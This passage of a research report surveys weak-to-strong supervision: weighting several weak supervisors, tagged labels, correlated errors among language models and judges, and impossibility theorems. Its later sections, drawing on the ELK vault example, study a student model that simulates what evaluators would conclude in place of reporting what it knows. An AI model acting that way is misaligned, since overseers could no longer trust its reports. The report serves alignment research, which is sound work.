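The other approach is to combine all the supervisors' answers into one set of labels. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, adapt boosting, an old technique that trains a series of weak models, each concentrating on the mistakes of those before it. Their supervisors are up to five copies of one language model. Copy t gets the weight

αₜ = log((1 − εₜ) / εₜ) − log((1 − ε₀) / ε₀),

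where εₜ is its error rate on the training tokens, with more weight on those that earlier copies got wrong, and ε₀ is the error rate before fine-tuning. If ε₀ is 50%, a copy with a 20% error rate gets a weight of 1.39 and one with 40% gets 0.41. The copies write each answer together, by averaging their predictions for every token with these weights. The student sees only the finished answer.

The table shows accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions, with supervisors of 3 billion parameters and a student of 7 billion. The student also trained on the correct answers that the supervisors had learned from, so the table includes a student trained only on those answers for comparison.

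| | ARC (science) | QuaRTz (qualitative reasoning) | Math-MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single supervisor | 54.0% | 81.3% | 61.7% |
| Merged supervisors | 57.0% | 85.2% | 64.0% |
| Student, correct answers only | 56.0% | 83.5% | 62.9% |
| Student, with single supervisor's labels added | 56.7% | 85.0% | 62.9% |
| Student, with merged labels added | 58.7% | 88.1% | 65.0% |
| Ceiling | 59.4% | 88.8% | 65.9% |

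The single supervisor's labels added at most 1.5 points to what the student had learned from the correct answers. The merged labels added between 2.1 and 4.6 points and brought the student within a point of its ceiling. When the supervisors trained on easy questions and labeled hard ones, merging improved the student by 1.3, 2.4 and 3.9 points. (The paper's text gives 1.17 for the last of these, which is really the student's remaining distance from its ceiling.)

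In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used five different small models, with accuracies from 68.5% to 73.1%, to supervise a 7-billion-parameter student. The task was to decide whether an answer to a science question was right. Their simplest method trains the student on every supervisor's label, using weights the researchers set in advance for each supervisor.

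In the Bayesian version, the student gives each answer k an amount of evidence, αₖ, and predicts that answer with probability αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the total evidence. The loss for a label k is log α₀ − log αₖ, and each label counts in proportion to both the supervisor's confidence and its preset weight. Multiplying all the evidence by ten leaves this loss unchanged, so how sure the student becomes depends on a separate penalty on evidence for the wrong answer. The student has no input or output for individual supervisors.

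| Supervisors and method | Without confidence loss | With confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best student of a single supervisor | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Three supervisors, preset weights | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| Three supervisors, Bayesian | 81.9% | 85.0% |
| Five supervisors, preset weights | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| Five supervisors, accuracies estimated from agreement | 83.2% | 85.5% |
| Five supervisors, Bayesian | 83.1% | 86.6% |

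Without the confidence loss, five supervisors were no better than the best one. Adding it let the Bayesian method beat the best single supervisor by 2.3 points, and the ceiling was 89.8%. On a task that required writing out details from spoken requests, the Bayesian student scored 0.721, the best student trained by a single supervisor scored 0.702, and the ceiling was 0.748.

Cui and colleagues report that their supervisors agreed on about 75% of the science questions, and take this as a sign that the supervisors complement each other well. But two supervisors who are each right 71% of the time and err independently would agree on only 59%. At 75% agreement, a typical pair is wrong together on about 16% of questions, twice as often as if their errors were independent.

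### The most accurate supervisor may not be the best teacher

In the same experiment, a less accurate supervisor produced a better student. OPT-1.3B was the fourth most accurate of the five supervisors, at 69.9%, behind GPT2-Large at 71.7%. But with the confidence loss, OPT-1.3B's student reached 84.1%, while GPT2-Large's reached 82.8%. With three training runs each, this difference could be chance, but Li and Cai show why it could also be real.

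They study numerical labels and a student that can represent only some patterns. Such a student keeps the part of its labels that fits those patterns and ignores the rest, which mathematicians call a projection. Each supervisor's label is the truth plus an error, and the student trains on a weighted average of the labels, with weights w that add up to 1. Its mean squared error is

R(w) = A + Σ wⱼ wₖ Γⱼₖ, summed over all pairs of supervisors j and k (including each with itself).

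A is the error that would remain even with perfect labels, because the student may not be able to fully represent the truth. Γⱼₖ is the average product of supervisor j's and supervisor k's errors, counting only the parts the student can represent.

With one supervisor, the student's error is A plus the part of the supervisor's error that it inherits. The student therefore beats its supervisor when A is smaller than the part it doesn't inherit. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) had already linked this gain to how much the student disagrees with a single supervisor.

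Suppose a student predicts house prices from floor area and age, which are all that matters in this example, so A is 0. Supervisor F overvalues large houses, with a mean squared error of 4. Supervisor G is swayed by the color of the wallpaper, which adds 9 to its mean squared error, and slightly overvalues old houses, which adds 1. Area, age and wallpaper color are unrelated to one another.

| Training labels | Error in the labels | Student's error |
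|---|---|---|
| F alone | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| G alone | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| 71% F, 29% G (most accurate labels) | 2.86 | 2.12 |
| 20% F, 80% G (best for this student) | 6.56 | 0.80 |

G is much less accurate than F but a much better teacher, because G's mistake is about wallpaper, which the student can't learn anything about. Choosing the weights that make the labels most accurate produces a worse student than training on G's labels alone. If the student could see photographs of the rooms, it would learn G's mistake too, and would do better learning from F.

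The weights can also be negative, as long as they add up to 1. Suppose a strong supervisor overvalues large houses by some amount and a weak one overvalues them by three times as much. Weights of 1.5 on the strong supervisor and −0.5 on the weak one give an error of 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = 0. This is the expert-minus-novice contrast applied to numbers instead of log probabilities.

For these linear students, training on a weighted average of labels gives the same result as training one student per supervisor and averaging their predictions with the same weights. A single student trained with a tag for each supervisor could make all of those predictions, so its operator could choose the weights after training and change them after learning more about the supervisors.

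No one knows how often, in practice, a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a teacher. In simulation, the rank correlation between the two was 0.34 when the supervisors' errors followed patterns and 0.70 when the errors pointed equally in all directions. All of Li and Cai's experiments are simulations, and their theory covers squared error and students that respond linearly to their labels. A fully fine-tuned language model doesn't respond linearly.

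### What a few clean labels buy

The operator of the house-price student can't calculate the best weights from the supervisors' labels alone. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which two supervisors give exactly the same labels but the truth is different. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world, and the reverse in the other. A student of the first supervisor does worse than that supervisor in one world and better in the other. Any rule that chooses weights from the labels alone has to choose the same weights in both worlds. Equal weights are the safest choice, and they add 0.25 to the squared error in either world.

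Some examples with correct answers settle the matter, and it doesn't take many. With n of these clean labels chosen at random, the expected cost of imperfect weights is at most

v² · d / n,

where v² bounds the mean squared size of the clean labels and d is at most the number of supervisors minus one. With five supervisors, v² = 1 and 100 clean labels, that is 0.04. The number of features the student uses doesn't appear in the formula, because the clean labels only have to decide among a few candidates.

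Training directly on the clean labels requires far more of them than using them only to weight the supervisors. Suppose the noise in the clean labels has a variance of 1, the student would have to learn the equivalent of 500 separate quantities from them, and the best mixture of five supervisors leaves an excess error of 0.5. Li and Cai estimate, assuming normally distributed data, that weighting the supervisors is better until there are roughly (500 − 4) / 0.5 ≈ 990 clean labels. Beyond that point, direct training is better because the extra error it incurs from label noise is smaller than the error the best mixture leaves.

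Random clean labels can miss rare cases. If one kind of question makes up 1% of the total, there is a 37% chance that 100 random clean labels include none of it. The weights could then be badly wrong for those questions.

### The missing experiment

None of these methods gives the student a tag showing which supervisor produced each label. The closest is an image classifier in *Co-advise* (2021), which has one output for the correct labels and one for each of two teachers with different designs. It reached 88.0% accuracy on images of 100 kinds of object, compared with 83.5% when a single output learned from all three sources. But it was trained on the correct labels, and there was no stronger teacher whose labels it could predict.

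A search of arXiv found no experiment that trains a strong student with a tag for each weak supervisor and then, at test time, uses a tag for a supervisor stronger than any in training. Harris and colleagues came close with their descriptions of ideal evaluators, but they did not use a series of progressively stronger supervisors.

Such an experiment would take little compute. Six of the Pythia models, which Agrawal and colleagues used to study the effect of size, could be the supervisors. These would range from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the student would have 12 billion. After fine-tuning the supervisors on correct answers, researchers would grade each by its accuracy on checked questions and drop any that did no better than chance. The student would train on labels from all but the two strongest supervisors, with the labeler's grade in the prompt. At test time, the researchers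 would set the grade to each of the two strongest supervisors' grades, which the student had never seen, and then to 100%.

Each question should go to a randomly chosen supervisor, so that the grade is unrelated to the topic. The grade has to be a number or a description, not just a name. Comparing the student with four others would help identify where any improvement came from.

| Comparison | Conclusion if it does as well as the tagged student |
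|---|---|
| Same labels, with the grades shuffled among them | The meaning of the grades made no difference |
| Trained only on the best available supervisor's labels | The weaker supervisors' labels added nothing |
| Same prompts, but no training on the weak labels | The student already knew the answers and needed only the prompt |
| All labels pooled without grades, with the confidence loss | Ordinary weak-to-strong training is enough |

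The experiment should include two students trained only on the best supervisor's labels, one with that supervisor's share of the labels and one with as many labels as the tagged student had. Otherwise a difference in the amount of data could be mistaken for an effect of the tag. The untrained student matters because Burns and colleagues suspect that their models' pretraining data already covered many of the tasks. Wen and colleagues' tasks would be a good choice, since most earlier methods reached a PGR of only about 0.2 on them and the datasets are public.

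To find out what the student has learned about the grades, the researchers should measure its accuracy and also check its answers to questions that the held-out supervisors get wrong. If it makes the same mistakes as those supervisors, it has learned how answers change as supervisors get stronger and is predicting the next supervisor in the series. If it answers correctly, it is treating a high grade as a request for the truth. If its answers stop changing at the highest grade it saw in training, it is neither predicting the next supervisor nor treating a high grade as a request for the truth.

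Researchers could start with an even simpler version. Burns and colleagues also made artificial supervisors by flipping the correct labels on the longest questions. Researchers could build three that are wrong on the longest 40%, 30% and 20% of questions, then ask the student for the labels of a supervisor that is wrong on the longest 10%, and of one that is never wrong. The error pattern is easy to copy, so an untagged student should learn it, and the trend across the three supervisors is clear. If a student can't extend this trend, it is unlikely to extend a subtler one.

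## Errors that every labeler shares

If every labeler makes the same mistake, no tag in the training data leads to the right answer. An operator might still hope to find the mistake by comparing the labelers with one another. For numerical labels, a short calculation shows why this fails. Write labeler j's label as

gⱼ = f + eⱼ,

where f is the truth and eⱼ is that labeler's error. Now suppose that the truth is really f + h and every error is really eⱼ − h. The labels stay exactly the same, whatever h is. Subtracting one label from another gives e₁ − e₂, and h cancels. As Li and Cai point out, disagreements between labelers reveal how their errors differ but not the error they have in common.

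In this example, doctors P and Q measure three tumors in millimeters, and the table shows two possible truths.

| | Tumor 1 | Tumor 2 | Tumor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's label | 12 | 20 | 31 |
| Q's label | 10 | 20 | 33 |
| First possible truth | 11 | 20 | 32 |
| Errors of P and Q | +1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Second possible truth | 14 | 23 | 35 |
| Errors of P and Q | −2, −4 | −3, −3 | −4, −2 |

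If the first truth is right, the average of the two labels is correct. If the second is right, perhaps because both doctors leave out the tumor's outer edge, the average is always 3 mm too small. A student trained with source tags learns to predict both doctors' labels, and its operator can weight the two predictions. But both doctors label tumor 2 as 20 mm, so any weights that add up to 1 give 20 mm, even if one weight is negative. Doubling P's labels and subtracting Q's gives 14 mm for tumor 1, which matches the second truth, but 29 mm for tumor 3, which is 6 mm too small.

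### Mistaking agreement for accuracy

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that labelers err independently, and a shared mistake can turn its ranking upside down.

Suppose three doctors answer yes-or-no questions. A is right 90% of the time. B and C trained at the same hospital, where they learned a rule that gives the wrong answer in 25% of cases. Each also makes separate mistakes in another 5%, so both are right 70% of the time. Apart from the bad rule, no two doctors are ever wrong about the same case. B and C then agree on 90% of cases, and each agrees with A on 60%. The agreement formula from the eye-scan example gives these estimates:

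| Doctor | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 61% |
| B | 70% | 95% |
| C | 70% | 95% |

The estimates reproduce every pattern of agreement exactly, so the operator can't detect the problem by checking the fit. When A disagrees with B and C, the model gives B and C's answer a probability above 99%, although that answer is usually wrong. An operator who used these estimates to choose a source tag would pick B or C and score 70% instead of 90%.

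*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tried the method on nine language models from seven families. On one dataset, the method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. It did slightly better than the vote on another dataset and about the same on two more. The best single model beat both methods on three of the four datasets, but finding that model requires known correct answers. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about pictures. On 2.5% of questions, the best model was right and the majority was wrong. Five of the 17 models belonged to one family and tended to make the same errors.

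### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also found more agreement between more accurate models, in a set of 130, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

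Shared errors also affect quality tags, because a judge model tends to overrate models that make the same mistakes it does. In the same paper, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model's answers correct 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model's real accuracy was 41% and the Llama model's was 51%.

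Kohli calculated how many independent votes a panel is worth, using

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and r = 0.391, the panel is worth 2.2 votes, and no number of additional judges with the same correlation could bring it above 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

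An error that most labelers share is less serious for a student trained on tagged labels than one they all share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A student trained on those models' tagged labels could in principle answer nearly all the questions correctly, if the operator knew which model to name for each one.

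*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 competition math problems, or 5.2%, though a mistake in the answer key would look the same. Estimates based on how each pair's errors overlap predicted only 2.3%. Chen also proved that these pairwise overlaps can't determine how often all the models are wrong together. If three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none.

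When the models could choose from a list of answers, at least one of them got each of 79 science questions right. Without the list, they all failed on 10 of those questions. A lucky guess by one model can hide a shared error, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often all the models fail together.

### Choosing different models and checking for contradictions

Choosing labelers from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both accept a false claim with probability

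p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

With one kind of probe reading the models' internal activity, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. Yet the rate of shared errors was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another kind of probe it was higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The formula shows why accuracy matters more than correlation. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces shared errors to 6.8%.

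Choosing models for diversity can still help. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen this way with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups voted for fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions on the difficult Humanity's Last Exam, but only about 0.2 per 100 on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

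Gorbett and colleagues can also detect some shared errors without an answer key. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The common-shift argument doesn't rule out this check, because the two claims can't both be true. Depending on the model pairs and data, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, after a correction for their tendency to say yes. It misses every case where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so training a model to be consistent makes its remaining errors harder to find this way.

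### Mistakes that human raters share

People's errors seem to overlap less than language models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Kohli estimated that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But the correct answer in those datasets was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a misconception held by most of them would count as correct.

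Working conditions could push raters in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress or distressing material may change which chatbot replies raters prefer. Suppose rested raters choose an accurate reply over a soothing one 70% of the time, and strained raters 40% of the time. If strained raters supply 80% of the labels, the accurate reply wins only 46% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to prefer the soothing one. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make the 46% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the bias.

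Mathematically, averaging labels cannot remove a shift that all labelers share. Strain may cause such a shift in preference labels, but this is still a hypothesis, for which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five predictions and a plan for a pilot study. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from workers who screen harmful content, with less from those who compare replies. Their review offers better support for a different shared bias, citing an analysis of existing preference data in which people tended to favor replies that matched a user's views.

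If strain affects raters' labels, a developer could tag each label with the rater's hours on shift, then set the tag to a low number of hours at test time. This would work only if rested raters supplied some of the labels. Timestamps are often available, but records of workload, breaks and earlier tasks usually aren't.

### A student that simulates ever better people

Even labelers with different blind spots may share the limits of human understanding. Christiano and colleagues describe a student that has to report whether anyone has tampered with a vault's camera, and they consider a series of increasingly better labelers for it. At each step, the student can fit the labels by simulating a better-informed person instead of reporting what it knows.

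The first labelers only watch the video, so the student can learn to predict what a viewer would conclude. To catch such a student, the developers have a person operate the vault, try to fool the viewers, and label the result. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. A viewer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nothing happened. Predicting the viewer gives the wrong label, but the student can instead simulate a viewer who checks all 100.

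Next, AI assistants teach the operators new science, so the operators can devise and recognize attacks that no unaided person would understand. The student can respond by simulating the best-informed person such assistants could teach. It would still miss an attack based on a property of transistors that even this person doesn't understand.

The three kinds of labeler that Christiano and colleagues describe would make a natural set of quality tags, though they were not discussing tags. A student could satisfy each tag by simulating a person with that level of understanding. When the operator asks for an ideal labeler, the student could simulate the best-informed person possible, who still would not know the truth on every question.

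Such a student would be good enough for many purposes. It would avoid every mistake that a very well-informed person would avoid, which may cover most of what a hospital or a software company needs. But it would fail on questions that no person could judge, which are the ones that concern Christiano and colleagues. They present the argument as a worst case that a safe method must rule out, not as a prediction of what training will produce.

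### What the impossibility theorems assume

Friedl and colleagues proved the two theorems described at the start of this report, one for evaluators who make mistakes in training and one for evaluators who make mistakes only outside it. The first theorem requires the mistakes to be learnable, meaning that the student's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict.

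Suppose an engineer misses a certain kind of bug 80% of the time, and a student is rewarded for matching the engineer's verdicts. On code with that bug, the student earns the reward 80% of the time by calling the code correct and 20% of the time by calling it faulty, so it earns the most by calling the code correct. If the engineer instead gave a wrong verdict on a random 20% of all programs, the student would earn the most by telling the truth, because the truth would still be the best guess of every verdict.

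The first theorem also assumes that the student is optimal for every set of conditions used in training, that the best answers depend on those conditions, and that an answer affects only its own reward. Friedl and colleagues assume throughout that the student and the developers describe the world with the same set of variables.

The second theorem also assumes that training does not favor one student over another that performs equally well. It shows that such training may produce a student that simulates the evaluator, but does not establish how likely this is.

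By the first theorem, learnable mistakes in untagged labels force an optimal student to simulate the evaluator. With tags, the developer wants the student to simulate each labeler under that labeler's own tag. No training example carries the ideal tag, so the first theorem doesn't determine the student's answers under that tag. The reasoning behind the second theorem still applies, because an honest student and one that simulates the best possible person would have the same training loss.

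### When errors shrink with skill

If the error that labelers share shrinks as their quality rises, a student can extend that trend to give more accurate answers than the best labeler. Suppose labelers with quality scores of 0.6 and 0.8 give average answers of 120 and 110 to a question whose true answer is 100. A student that extends the line to a score of 1 answers 100. The expert-minus-novice contrast relies on the same kind of trend.

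Extending the trend requires labelers of several known levels, a scale on which 1 means "no error" rather than "best available", and errors that shrink in a regular way. But the same two labels could also come from a question whose true answer is 90, where every labeler adds 10 regardless of skill. The student would still answer 100, because extending the trend removes only the part of the error that depends on skill.

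The finding that stronger models make more similar mistakes suggests that shared errors may persist as models improve, but it doesn't prove this, because stronger models also make fewer mistakes overall. Chen's 17 problems don't prove it either, because the right answer could have become steadily more probable from the weakest model to the strongest without any model giving it. Researchers could test this by measuring the probability of the right answer in models of increasing strength.

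### Whether pretraining supplies a concept of truth

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that labels only have to point to knowledge the student already has. They reason that a model that predicts the world well must already understand what is happening, and that translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer questions. If training favors this solution, it is more likely to produce some students than others that are equally good, so the second theorem doesn't apply.

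*Great Models Think Alike* offers some evidence from students trained on a weak supervisor's labels. The students correctly answered 71.9% of the test questions that the supervisor got wrong but the larger model could answer after fine-tuning on correct labels, so they were mostly not imitating their supervisor. In the experiments with "quirky" models, researchers also found right answers inside a network whose prompt named a flawed labeler.

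This works only if the student knows the answer and "true" is easier to learn from the labels than "what people would say". The second condition is the doubtful one. Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe proposals for recognizing a student that simulates people. Such a student has to contain something like a model of human beliefs, so its internal activity should help a second model predict what a person would say. Developers could then penalize students whose activity helps with this prediction. This would be harder with a tagged student, which has to model its labelers to answer under their tags. The test would have to show whether the student still relies on that model when the tag is set to the ideal labeler.

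### Checking a few answers

One verified answer can distinguish between possibilities that no number of ordinary labels could. If a surgeon removes tumor 2 and it measures 23 mm, the first possible truth is wrong. But this measurement reveals the sizes of the other two tumors only if the doctors make the same error on all three. As the previous section described, an operator may need only a few verified answers to weight several supervisors, but a small random sample can easily miss a rare kind of question.

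The verified answers must not contain the labelers' shared error. Some methods correct a panel of judges by comparing it with a trusted reference set. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people who built the reference set share the judges' biases, the correction will be wrong and nothing will reveal it. The paper derives a way to estimate how far the reference set shares the judges' error, but every real panel tested violated the model behind the estimate. It is safer to verify answers with a measurement, by running a program or against a later event than with another opinion from the same profession.

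Knowing how the labelers go wrong can replace some checking. If the operator learns that both doctors leave out a 1.5 mm edge on each side, adding 3 mm to every label corrects the shared error. Li and Cai prove more generally that when supervisors' labels come from known linear rules, the labels determine everything about the truth except what every rule erases.

### Asking labelers to predict one another

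People's predictions of how others will answer can also reveal that the majority is wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. The method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted, called the "surprisingly popular" answer.

Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (It isn't; Harrisburg is.) Suppose also that they all know 35% of people would say "no" if the right answer were "no", and 5% would if it were "yes". Before thinking about the question, they consider both answers equally likely. By Bayes' rule, someone who leans toward "no" thinks it has an 87.5% chance of being right and predicts that 0.875 × 35% + 0.125 × 5% ≈ 31% of people will say "no". Someone who leans toward "yes" thinks "no"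 has about a 41% chance of being right and predicts that 17% will say it.

| | Share of people | Prediction for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| People who answer yes | 65% | 17% |
| People who answer no | 35% | 31% |
| Everyone, on average | | 22% |

Only 35% say no, but this is more than the average prediction of 22%, so the method correctly chooses no. This works because nobody is certain which answer is right, so each prediction lies between 5%, the share who would say no if yes were right, and 35%, the share who say no when no is right. The average prediction must therefore be below 35%. If yes were right, only 5% would say no, which is below every prediction, and the method would choose yes.

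The common-shift argument doesn't apply, because the predictions provide information that ordinary labels lack. Collecting them takes more work, and people have to answer honestly and have a roughly accurate idea of how opinion would divide in each case. The right answer must also attract more people when it is true than when it is false. If nobody would say no in either case, answers and predictions are the same whatever the truth.

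Language models can make such predictions too. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) tried a variant with three models that marked student work. It averaged the models' predictions and chose the mark with the highest probability, rather than a mark that was more popular than expected. Models that share a misconception may also fail to predict that anyone would disagree with it.

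A developer could train a tagged student on both the labelers' answers and their predictions of each other's answers, then have it simulate every labeler on a new question and look for the surprisingly popular answer. This could recover the view of a knowledgeable minority without anyone identifying its members in advance, but not an answer that no labeler had any reason to give.
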